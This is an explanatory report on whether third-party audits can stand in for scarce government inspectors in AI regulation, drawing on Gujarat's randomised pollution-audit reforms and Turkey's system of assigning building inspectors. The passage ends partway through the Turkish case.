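# Can third-party AI auditing work where governments have few inspectors?

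## How third-party auditing works and why governments with few inspectors turn to it

In a third-party audit, one organisation assesses another, and someone else relies on the result. Accountants audit companies so that investors can trust the accounts. Engineers check buildings, laboratories test food for export, and private firms measure emissions from factory chimneys. Governments often write such audits into law, especially where they have few inspectors of their own. Third-party auditing is now extending to artificial intelligence. Many governments have written AI strategies, policies or draft laws that they lack the staff to enforce, and private auditors are the obvious substitute. It is much less obvious whether auditors can fill that role when the government behind them is short of staff.

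In an invented but ordinary case, a health ministry buys an AI triage system for its clinics. A nurse types in a patient's age, temperature and symptoms, and the software classifies the patient as urgent, routine or fit to go home. Such a system is attractive in a country like Ghana, which has one doctor for every 6,355 people, according to an article by David King Boison on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The system's developer, a foreign company, claims 94 per cent accuracy in its brochure, but nobody at the ministry knows whether that figure holds for the ministry's patients.

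Testing the software is fairly routine. Someone has to collect perhaps two thousand past cases with recorded outcomes, run them through the software, count the seriously ill patients it would have sent home, and check whether these errors are more common among infants or in clinics with patchy records. But this requires a data scientist, a clinician and a contract that gives them access to the system. The ministry has none of these, so it pays an outside firm to run the test or tells the developer to pay one.

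### Who audits, who relies, and what a certificate adds

Every audit has three parties. The auditor assesses a plant, building, set of accounts or AI system. The audited party is the firm or agency responsible for it, and the relying party acts on the report without repeating the work. In an audit of whether the triage software ranks patients correctly, the audited party is the developer. In an audit of whether nurses ever overrule the software, the audited party is the ministry, as deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use). The ministry also relies on the report, as do its patients, although they will never read it.

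That double position is common, and it is awkward because a ministry that has announced a purchase has its own reasons to want a clean report. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, summarised in EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, found that countries were weakest on AI in public services. Governments were moving to regulate private AI while often failing to disclose or monitor their own.

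Writers on AI disagree about what "third-party" means. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited party did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, and calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, also includes auditors whom the audited party picks and pays. The broader sense is more useful here because laws on pollution, buildings and company accounts have commonly let the audited party hire the auditor, which raises the question of how this affects the audit report. Raji and colleagues warn that if the audited party chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result may be no different in practice from a company auditing itself.

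Auditing is easily confused with certification, accreditation and government inspection. An auditor gathers evidence and reports whether the audited party meets a stated requirement. In certification, a body with the standing to do so decides, based on that evidence, to declare that the product or organisation complies. Accreditation formally recognises that an auditing firm or laboratory is competent to do a stated kind of work. Government inspection is the state's own check. Inspectors can usually arrive uninvited and order an activity to stop, while private auditors enter by contract and write a report.

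*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a scheme Malta designed that separates the audit of an AI system from the decision to certify it. A company that wants a certificate applies to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state regulator. The authority issues a letter of intent, and the company then appoints a systems auditor whose competence the authority has tested. The auditor examines the system, and the authority decides whether to certify it. The certificate must be renewed every two years, and each renewal or material change to the software requires a new audit. The rule on changes matters particularly for AI because a developer can alter a triage system overnight, leaving a ministry with an audit report that no longer describes the software it uses.

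The scheme suits a state that has some skilled staff but too few to examine every system. Malta still needs people who can tell a good auditor from a bad one, and it lets the company choose among approved auditors.

### What thin capacity looks like

A regulator has thin inspection capacity when it has too few skilled staff, laboratories or funds to check most of what it regulates. Some governments have no AI regulator.

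Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, described AI regulation in four countries as of late April 2026. Bangladesh's new national AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies, compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems, and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expected one of these bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most with no background in machine learning. Indonesia's 2020 AI strategy called for an AI ethics council, but the council still did not exist in late April 2026.

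Ghana's government has committed to setting up a Responsible AI Authority within the first year of its AI strategy, which it launched in April 2026. The Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the authority as independent and well resourced. The Data Protection Commission is to host it at first. In early November, *Ghana's AI strategy left out the power sector* (2026), by an energy engineer, still described the authority as a commitment, and a bill to create an agency for AI ethics and safety rules had yet to go before Parliament. Boison's list of the authority's duties includes drafting a legislative agenda, coordinating ministries, monitoring progress each quarter and representing Ghana abroad, but not testing AI products.

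Rwanda has moved furthest of the four this year. Its Cabinet approved a National AI Agency on 8 June, and on 27 October President Paul Kagame named three senior officials to run it, as allAfrica's *Rwanda: National AI Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026) reported. The April account is therefore out of date on Rwanda. It may also have been too harsh at the time, because Chowdhury and Das wrote that the Responsible AI Office from Rwanda's 2023 policy had yet to open, while iAfrica reported that the new agency was taking over the duties of an AI Office inside the technology ministry. The policy needed an estimated US$76.5 million over five years, but Rwanda had raised only US$1.2 million as of 2023.

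A government can have a staffed AI agency and still lack an inspectorate. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, told The New Times, for *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, that the agency would be the country's "central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development". Its mandate includes ethics and safety, but Moses Mugisha, who heads a Rwandan law students' forum, argued in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026) that it seems to emphasize promotion and to have little clear power to compel anyone. Rwanda also has no binding AI-specific duties to enforce yet.

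These four are not unusual. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviewed twenty African countries and found that over half had published or drafted an AI strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a monitoring framework. Rich countries have trouble too. The European Union's AI Office has around 140 staff, but by Chowdhury and Das's count only eight of the 27 member states had formally designated their enforcement bodies, a step due by August 2025.

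Existing regulators could take on some of the work. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with officials and experts from 12 countries, most African countries already have data protection authorities, telecoms regulators and sector bodies with relevant mandates, and strengthening those may be more feasible than passing a new AI law. But these regulators lack the technical capacity to assess AI risks, and companies abroad build most of the systems they would have to assess.

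### Why private auditors look like the answer

The most obvious reason governments turn to third-party auditing is that the audited party can pay the auditor's fee, whereas inspectors' salaries come from the state budget. A government that cannot fund its AI office can still require developers to submit an audit report.

Governments also turn to outside auditors because skilled people are scarce. Carl Mabuka, who helps run a software company in Kigali, once needed someone to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. He wrote in allAfrica's *Rwanda: From Policy to People* (2026) that he knew of only two people in the city who could do it, and both were booked for the year. He added that a good Rwandan engineer can earn in a month from a Berlin company what a local contract pays in a quarter. His firm would gain from a deeper pool of talent, as he admits. A ministry on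 civil-service pay will struggle to hire such people. A private firm can pay more and spread one specialist over several clients or countries.

Another argument for third-party auditing is that developers keep their code, data and test results secret. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that an outside auditor can have secure, privileged access to this material and check the developer's claims against it, so the claims can be verified without making the material public.

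Governments that use third-party auditors still need capable staff. Mugisha argues that a regulator who cannot interpret a risk assessment cannot judge compliance, and the same applies to an audit report. The engineer writing on Ghana's power sector wants data scientists inside the regulators for the same reason, along with contracts that give the state the right to audit any model used for billing or disconnection. Private auditing does not create skills that a country lacks, and AI assessors are scarce in richer places too. It can, however, let a few competent officials oversee more AI systems, provided the audit reports are accurate.

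### Five ways an audit regime fails

If the triage developer must give the ministry an audit report each year, the auditor may come to serve the developer's interests, a problem called capture. Capture can happen without a bribe or even a conversation, because an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year knows which findings will annoy the developer. Regulators can be captured too, for instance when their officials expect to work for the companies they oversee.

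Auditor shopping is less subtle. The developer asks three firms how strict they are about missed infant cases and hires the most lenient, or it drops an auditor after a bad report and finds another. The auditors who stay in business may all be sincere, but they are the ones developers chose for their leniency.

An honest auditor can also do incompetent work. It might test the triage system on tidy records from a teaching hospital in the capital and never learn how the software handles a rural clinic's half-completed forms. AI auditing is prone to this because it has few settled methods or standards. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities, and fewer than 5 per cent of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Most of the audits also lacked an external,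 independent auditor. Over 66 per cent of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe research better than commercial practice, but a ministry looking for an agreed method would not find one in this literature.

Forgery is cruder than capture because nobody runs the test. The auditor copies last year's report and changes the date, or the developer buys a certificate from a firm that exists mainly to issue them. Unlike a captured auditor's lenient report, a forged one has no evidence behind it, so it ought to be easier to expose if anyone asks for the working papers.

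In the last failure, the auditor is not at fault. The auditor correctly reports that the software sends home one seriously ill infant in ten, but the ministry files the report and the clinics keep using the software. Ghana's customs service has already run AI without a working way to respond to what it produces. Priscilla Asantewaa Boateng reports in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Governance Gap* (2026) that the service began using a system called Publican AI at Tema Port in February 2026 to flag suspicious import declarations. Customs revenue rose by half within weeks, but every dispute went to a secretariat in Accra that sat only twice a week. In April, freight forwarders went on strike over the lack of a functioning appeals process. The strike was about appeals rather than audits, but a correct audit report would have faced the same sort of delay.

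### When a false pass pays

Capture, shopping and forgery all end in a false pass, a report of compliance where the audited party did not comply. An auditor's incentive to issue one depends on four quantities. Let *b* be what the auditor gains from leniency, such as a renewed contract, a bribe or money saved by skipping tests. Let *q* be the chance of a back-check, an unannounced repeat of part of the audit by an independent body. Let *d* be the chance that a back-check, if it happens, exposes the false pass. Let *L* be the auditor's loss on exposure, including fines, a lost licence and lost clients.

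The auditor gets *b* for certain and loses *L* with probability *q* × *d*. On average, then, a false pass pays when

*b* > *q* × *d* × *L*

With invented values of *b* = 20, *q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = 100, the expected loss from lying is 16, less than the gain *b*, so lying is profitable. If the chance of a back-check, *q*, rises to 0.3, the expected loss becomes 24 and lying is no longer profitable. The break-even point is a back-check on one report in four.

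| *b* | *q* | *d* | *L* | Expected loss | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 16 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 100 | 24 | No |
| 20 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 100 | 12 | Yes |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Yes |

A government can influence any of the four. Having a regulator or a lottery pick the auditor lowers *b* because the client can no longer reward a friendly report with more work. Spending on back-checks raises *q*. In Gujarat, India, an experiment that combined such measures made pollution auditors' reports more truthful.

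The third row of the table is a particular worry for AI. When a chimney measurement is repeated, the inspector knows what the instrument should read. Someone repeating part of a triage audit may have a newer version of the software, a different sample of patients and no agreed threshold for failure, and an auditor under suspicion can blame any of these if the results differ. So *d* may well be low, which would mean paying for many more back-checks.

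The condition is a simplification. It assumes the auditor cares only about money, and it doesn't cover honest incompetence or accurate reports that nobody acts on. It also covers one report at a time, which makes fixed penalties look more effective than they are. An auditor that sells ten false passes before anyone checks has made 200, but it can lose a licence worth 100 only once. On the other hand, an auditor with many honest clients also loses their fees if its reputation is ruined, so *L* is larger for an established firm than for a new one.

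The fourth row shows the main problem for a country with few inspectors. Suppose the law sets a penalty of 100 but the state imposes it in only one case out of five, because the regulator has no lawyer, the court takes six years or the auditor has a relative in the ministry. The auditor's real *L* is then 20. Even if the government back-checks every report, the expected loss is only 16, against a gain of 20. A state that hires private auditors because it cannot enforce its rules on developers must then enforce rules on the auditors. This is the same kind of job, though easier because there are fewer auditors than systems. Some of *L* can come from outside the state, as when a foreign accreditation body withdraws its recognition or a buyer refuses the next contract. Where courts and regulators are weak, those losses may make up most of *L*.

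## Pollution audits in Gujarat

Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, has relied on private pollution auditors since the 1990s. Four economists ran a large randomised experiment there on how to stop such auditors from lying. The state's textile mills, dye works and chemical plants release waste into the air and rivers, and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board must keep them within legal limits. Pande and Datla (2016) report in *Fighting Pollution with Data*, a Harvard teaching case, that the board had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants in the mid-1990s.

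### An audit for less than the cost of the samples

In 1995 farmers sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping effluent into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Gujarat High Court then ordered third-party audits of polluting plants, on top of the board's own inspections. (3ie is a grant-making organisation that helped fund the later experiment.) Under the scheme, which began in 1996, plants in the dirtiest category had to use an engineering college as their auditor. Plants in the next category, mostly textile mills, hired a private firm and paid it directly.

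The scheme had safeguards against conflicts of interest. Audit firms could not work as consultants to the plants they audited, and from 2010 they could keep a client for only three years in a row. Each audit team needed four people with degrees in engineering or science, had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false readings, and it could close a plant that filed no audit.

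These rules did not regulate the price of an audit. An auditor had to visit each plant in three different seasons, take air and water samples and have a laboratory analyse them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimated that this cost about INR 40,000 for a textile plant, or about 800 US dollars at the time. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying INR 24,000 on average. In interviews, auditors and plant owners said that a plant could get a report for INR 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the samples.

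Rakesh Shah, a veteran auditor, told Pande and Datla that he charged INR 80,000 to 150,000 and refused to bid for work. Some competitors charged as little as INR 20,000. He said he would have to cut corners to win a bidding war against 45 other firms.

Officials and manufacturers both thought little of the audits. Officials only skimmed most reports because they did not believe the figures. In 2005 a group of manufacturers sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never used them. The High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to start using the reports. Hardik Shah, who ran the board (and is not related to the auditor), said that he had a "gut feeling" about some of the auditors but "no proof".

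### Four changes at once

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan designed the experiment, which began in 2009 in partnership with the board. They randomly divided all 473 plants in the second category around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the economists changed four things.

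The scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. More audit firms volunteered than were needed, so each firm received plants in proportion to its number of certified teams.

They also stopped the plant from paying its auditor. A central pool, which the researchers funded with grant money, paid the auditor a flat INR 45,000 regardless of the findings. This covered the sampling and left a small profit.

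Engineering colleges then back-checked 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet by the same methods. The colleges did not compete with the firms they checked, because their own audits covered only the dirtiest category of plant. A firm that audited five plants made fifteen visits, so it would have had a 96 per cent chance of at least one back-check if the colleges had picked visits independently.

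In the first year, nobody told the auditors what would happen if they did badly. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant *p* they calculated

Δ*p* = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts soot and sulphur dioxide on the same scale. If an auditor reports 140, the college finds 240 and the standard deviation is 100, Δ*p* is −1. The researchers averaged these scores over six water pollutants and over three air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average. Chance errors in opposite directions offset each other, while consistent under-reporting pulls the score below zero.

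The least accurate quarter of auditors earned INR 35,000 per audit, the next quarter INR 40,000 and the more accurate half INR 52,500. The average stayed at INR 45,000, so the bonus did not raise the scheme's cost.

### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors there. The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler chimney, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the control group reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did.

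The false readings were also suspiciously similar. Auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73 per cent of control plants, but the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who measured properly and then changed the results to favour the client would have had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so it is more likely that many auditors simply wrote down a figure just under the limit.

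Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the colleges' readings at control plants were within the limits. The auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher, so about 29 per cent of their readings at these plants were false passes. The reforms cut that rate by 81 per cent.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| False passes, water pollutants | 27% | 11% |
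| False passes, air pollutants | 31% | about 0% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, by colleges | 19% | 14% |

Each false-pass rate for reformed audits is the ordinary rate minus the estimated effect of the reforms. The last two rows show that some cheating continued, since auditors in the reformed group still reported far more plants just under the limit than the colleges did.

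### The same auditors under both systems

The reformed scheme might simply have attracted better auditors. Audit firms volunteered for it, and an honest firm had more reason to want a job that paid for real sampling.

But some firms worked in both groups at once, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, auditing some plants that had hired them and others assigned to them by lot. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reformed system than at a control plant. Across all firms, the gap was 15 points, so recruiting better firms does not explain the result.

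Extra income does not explain the difference either. If higher fees had simply let firms do better work, they would have improved at both kinds of plant. The evidence is weaker for the readings that the colleges back-checked, where the within-firm difference had the expected sign but was too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot be impartial, however hard they try. In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors was enough to make the same audit firms report quite differently. A place with few qualified auditors can therefore get better reports from the firms it already has.

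### Where pollution fell

Between April and July 2011, about six months after the last audits, survey teams measured emissions at 408 of the 473 plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group than in the control group. Water pollutants were 0.30 standard deviations lower, and air pollutants were 0.05 lower, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These units don't show how dirty the plants were. The legal limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was 30 milligrams per litre. Plants whose effluent received no further treatment elsewhere averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. If their oxygen demand fell by the average for water pollutants, it fell by about 61 milligrams per litre, which would have left their average at more than four times the limit. It is therefore unsurprising that the share of all readings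 within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, perhaps because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. According to the board's penalty records, when inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 per cent.

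A few heavily polluting control plants also strongly affect the average. When the economists capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They defend the larger figure by noting that these plants had long records of violations and also did badly on other pollutants.

The researchers estimated the cost of the reforms at about 1,300 US dollars per plant and the benefits at about 7,300. They call these figures tentative. The costs leave out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefits depend on damage estimates that may not apply to Gujarat.

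### What the experiment leaves open

With only 473 plants, the economists could not test each of the four changes separately, so they tested them as one package. They argue that the changes depend on one another. With back-checks alone, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, because plants would still choose whom to hire. Assigning auditors at random would fail if the fee did not cover the work. Without back-checks, auditors could easily pocket higher fees or share them with the plant.

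Two comparisons give weak evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Pollution readings at reformed plants fell during the first year as the plants cleaned up, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at a control plant also became more accurate at control plants. But neither comparison was randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time.

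The trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors to find ways around it. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they checked. But a permanent scheme would give auditors more to lose, since exclusion would mean missing out on many years of work.

Research money funded the central pool, and the research team drew the lots. A government that copied the scheme would have to collect the fees itself and justify the rate to plants used to paying half as much. Better auditors also cannot help with plants that do not let them in. About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and some of the evidence suggests that especially dirty plants were among them.

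### Was the result obvious?

In *Illustrating the obvious*, gulzar05 (2015), who blogs about Indian public policy, doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors whom the polluter picks and pays. The blogger considered the old system a straw man, since some Indian states already used independent, randomly assigned audits for small engineering works such as school buildings, and thought a management institute could have recommended the same reform faster and more cheaply.

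Hardik Shah, the auditors and the plant owners all said the audits were bad, but they did not know how bad, or whether anything short of abolition would help. The plant owners had just spent five years in court trying to get rid of the audits. The board could not prove its suspicion, and to change the system it needed the consent of its directors and of auditors who were profiting from it. Shah later credited the study's "clear, transparent and convincing results" with winning both groups over. gulzar05 also concedes that the study created the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

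Few regulators had adopted this remedy, even if it was obvious. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. They had evidently missed the school buildings, and Turkey has since begun assigning building inspectors, but they described the usual practice correctly. Common sense also could not have predicted that air readings would become accurate while air pollution hardly changed.

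The blogger gulzar05 also doubted that a state which had tolerated such gross violations would suddenly start doing the work an audit scheme requires, and this objection has held up better. Even a well-designed scheme needs officials to run the lottery, organise the back-checks, read the reports and pursue violators until they pay.

### More inspections, little effect

While the audit experiment was running, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran another on the board's own inspectors. They doubled the inspection rate at some plants and had the extra visits allocated at random, but compliance rose only slightly (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018).

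Duflo and colleagues attributed the weak result to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, they estimated that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. A random visit often goes to a plant that is clean, or not dirty enough to risk a serious penalty.

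A lottery is a good way to choose auditors but a poor way to choose which plants to inspect. It stops plants from picking auditors they know to be lenient, but it would also stop officials from targeting plants they know pollute heavily. Officials may also spare their friends, but in Gujarat the board's discretion did more good than harm.

The board still had poor information about what plants emitted, and the 2018 study concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Accurate audits could supply better information. A regulator with few inspectors could have auditors cover all the plants and send its own staff to the worst ones, instead of spreading extra visits evenly.

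### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved the new audit design in 2012. The High Court had created the audits, so it had to approve any change, and the reform took effect only in January 2015.

According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, the board's online system now assigns auditors to plants automatically and at random, so neither officials nor auditors have a say. J-PAL, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took part in the experiment. Plants still pay for the audits, but the price is fixed, so they cannot shop for a cheaper report.

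Back-checks have fared worse. When the reform began, J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked. In 2019, four years into the scheme, 3ie found that on-site rechecking had not started and officials were still checking only the written reports. That might catch a missing page or a report copied from last year, but an invented reading just below the limit looks the same on paper as a real one.

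Nobody at the board gave 3ie a reason. 3ie suggests the cause may have been a shortage of people or money, or the influence of existing auditors. One former official said the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later.

Paying auditors for accuracy depends on back-checks, so without them Gujarat was running about half of the package that the economists had tested. A plant can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without on-site back-checks the bribe is unlikely to be discovered. Gujarat's scheme therefore cannot be assumed to reduce false passes by 81 per cent, as the tested package did.

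Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on their own versions of the model but had not adopted them as of 2019, when plants there certified their own compliance in an annual statement. Neither state had established auditors to assign or a court order to support the change, and 3ie thought that changing their inspection rules would be open to legal challenge.

### India's national rules

A decade after Gujarat's reform, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025, and they took effect on publication. The rules create a profession of registered environment auditors, who can sample emissions, report violations and calculate compensation for damage. A designated agency certifies the auditors, based on either an examination or experience, and monitors their work. The ministry presents the audits as a supplement to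 government inspection.

Audits have little government inspection to supplement. The environmental news site Mongabay India reported in September 2025 that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts in India's state pollution boards were vacant.

The rules on who chooses the auditor are hard to reconcile. Rule 13 assigns auditors to projects by "a random assignment method", but rule 3 lists among an auditor's tasks audits done "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company that runs the project. Mongabay India interprets this to mean that companies can hire auditors for their own compliance purposes, while the boards assign auditors for official checks.

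That division becomes a problem when the two kinds of report mix. Mongabay India also cites research on pollution boards in the Indo-Gangetic Plain, India's most polluted region, which found that companies often hired their own auditors to get permits because the boards lacked the capacity to check. A board with half its posts empty will be tempted to accept any report it receives. Auditors also have a legal right to enter a site and take samples only on projects that a government body has assigned, so an auditor hired by the company sees only what the contract allows.

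The rules also do not settle who pays, since Rule 14 leaves the audit fee and how it is paid to government guidelines. They mention neither a central pool nor back-checks, although the agency's general duty to monitor auditors would allow both. The rules forbid auditors to have a financial interest in the company, accept gifts or audit their own earlier work. An auditor who falsifies data can lose its registration. Gujarat had similar bans and penalties in the years when 29 per cent of readings were false passes.

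If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, provided that the official's side gives written reasons and a senior civil servant approves. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, two law students object that this reduces the audit to advice. They would make an audit report binding unless someone shows bias or a serious error. Gujarat's record suggests caution, since this change would make a lenient report harder to overturn. But under the current rule, an official under pressure could also override an accurate report that embarrasses a well-connected company.

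The students' other complaint is more persuasive. The agency must publish a register of auditors, but nobody has to publish the audits, and auditors must keep what they learn confidential. Gujarat's system began when farmers downstream of a factory went to court. Under the national rules, farmers in the same position could learn who had audited the factory but not what the auditor had found.

Even when an audit report shows serious violations, a regulator must be able to act on it. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's pollution control board, told Mongabay India that the boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation, which causes delays. The Supreme Court strengthened the boards' powers in August 2025 by ruling that they could impose damages for environmental harm.

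There is little sign that audits under the national rules had begun in earnest by late 2026. In June, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, told the news agency ANI that companies holding environmental permissions must now submit an audit, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). He described the rules as complete and discussed how the audits would affect compliance, but reported no results. On 1 December, India Briefing's *India's Environment Audit Rules* (2026) was still advising businesses on how to prepare for the audits.

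## Building inspection in Turkey

The Indian state of Gujarat stopped polluters from choosing their own auditors. On 1 January 2019, Turkey made a similar change nationwide to the choice of inspectors for new buildings, where a single false pass can kill hundreds of people. Four years later, two earthquakes brought down thousands of buildings in the south and exposed a great deal of bad construction, but most of it predated the 2019 change and so could not show whether the change had worked.

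### Private inspectors after the 1999 earthquake

Until 1999 Turkey checked construction under its general zoning law, which made an engineer or architect, the *fenni mesul*, technically responsible for each site. In August of that year an earthquake near Istanbul killed about 17,500 people. *6 Şubat 2023 Kahramanmaraş Depremleri Sonrası Yapı Denetim Sisteminin Değerlendirilmesi* (İnce and Soylu, 2024) traces the present system to that disaster. In 2000 the government introduced licensed inspection firms by decree in 27 provinces. The decree did not last, and the next year parliament passed Law 4708, the Law on Building Inspection (*Yapı Denetimi Hakkında Kanun*, Resmî Gazete, 2001). The law began in 19 pilot provinces and has applied nationwide since 1 January 2011.

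The environment ministry licenses inspection firms. Architects and engineers must own all of a firm's shares, and the firm may do only inspection work. Before construction starts, the firm checks the soil report, the drawings and the structural calculations, and gives its opinion to the municipality, which issues the building permit. During construction, it compares the work with the approved drawings and has laboratories test the materials. If the builder departs from the permit, the firm must tell the municipality within three working days. It shares liability for structural damage for 15 years after the building comes into use.

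The inspection firm audits the owner and the builder. The municipality and the building's future residents rely on its reports, and many of those residents have not yet bought their flats when the inspector approves the foundations. The law exempts public buildings, small detached houses and most small rural homes.

### A fixed fee and a free choice

Turkey changed how building inspectors are paid before it changed how they are chosen. Under a 2013 provision, the owner pays the fee into an account at a provincial government office, which pays the inspection firm from it. The fee is now 1.5 per cent of the building's estimated cost, with discounts in industrial zones, and the firm may not ask the owner for anything more. A firm that takes money outside the account, or accepts a job at a different price, can be fined 3 per cent of the value of all its contracts.

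On paper, owners could not look for a cheaper inspection, but until the end of 2018 they could still look for a more lenient one. Even though inspectors were paid through a state account, they could hope for the same developer's next contract. The law did bar owners from letting their building contractor sign the inspection contract for them, since the contractor would then be hiring its own inspector.

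According to a legal note on Mondaq, the 2019 reform was a response to close commercial ties between inspection firms and contractors, and to a belief among owners and contractors that inspection was a formality. In a master's thesis on the province of Konya, Arslan (2025) reviewed earlier Turkish research and found that it had treated these ties as the system's biggest problem.

### How the ministry assigns inspectors

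Parliament voted in May 2018 to have inspection firms assigned to buildings. Each city now has a list of firms for each of three classes of building, and a firm appears on the lists for the classes it is qualified to inspect. Every firm started with a score of zero, and a draw in front of a notary set the starting order. When a new building needs an inspector, the ministry's electronic system picks the firm with the lowest score on the relevant list and adds the value of the contract to that firm's score. If two firms have the same score, the one with the lower licence number gets the job.

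Suppose three firms on a list have scores of 900,000, 700,000 and 400,000 lira. The third firm gets the next job because its score is the lowest. If the contract is worth 200,000 lira, the firm's score rises to 600,000, which is still the lowest, so it gets the following job too. If that contract is worth 350,000 lira, the firm's score rises to 950,000 and the second firm is next.

Chance decides only the starting order of the inspection firms, so the official description of the system as a draw can mislead. After that, a workload queue is meant to give the firms on a list roughly equal amounts of business. Anyone who knew the firms' scores could work out which came next. A developer with two projects ready could then submit the one that would go to a friendly inspector and hold back the other. This may never have happened, but drawing lots for every building would prevent it.

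The owner still signs the contract with the firm that the system has picked, but can no longer end it at will. The ministry decides which grounds for termination are acceptable and must approve the reason in each case. Without that rule, an owner could keep dismissing inspectors until the system assigned a lenient one.

The environment ministry's 2023 amendment of the assignment rules, *Yapı Sahipleri ile Yapı Denetimi Hizmet Sözleşmesi İmzalayacak Yapı Denetim Kuruluşlarının Elektronik* (Çevre, Şehircilik ve İklim Değişikliği Bakanlığı, 2023), penalizes inspection firms that fail to put staff on a building they have been assigned. Such a firm loses the job and leaves the assignment queue for 60 days, or 90 days in industrial zones, where the inspection fee can be cut by up to half. Presumably firms had been turning down the badly paid work.

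Owners of smaller buildings can still, or can again, choose their own inspector if the floor area is below a limit set by the ministry. Under a paragraph added to the law in December 2024, if such a building later grows past the limit, the inspector must report the change and the system must assign a firm before work continues. A firm that continues anyway cannot take new work for three months and is fined half its fee.

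### What assignment does to an inspector's incentives

Assignment removes only part of *b*, the auditor's gain from leniency. A firm's income now depends on its place in the queue, not on how well it inspects, so strict and careless firms receive about the same contract value. This improves on a market that favoured careless firms, but *b* also includes the money a firm saves by skipping work, which assignment does not reduce. With its income more or less fixed, a firm can most obviously increase its profit by spending less on each building.

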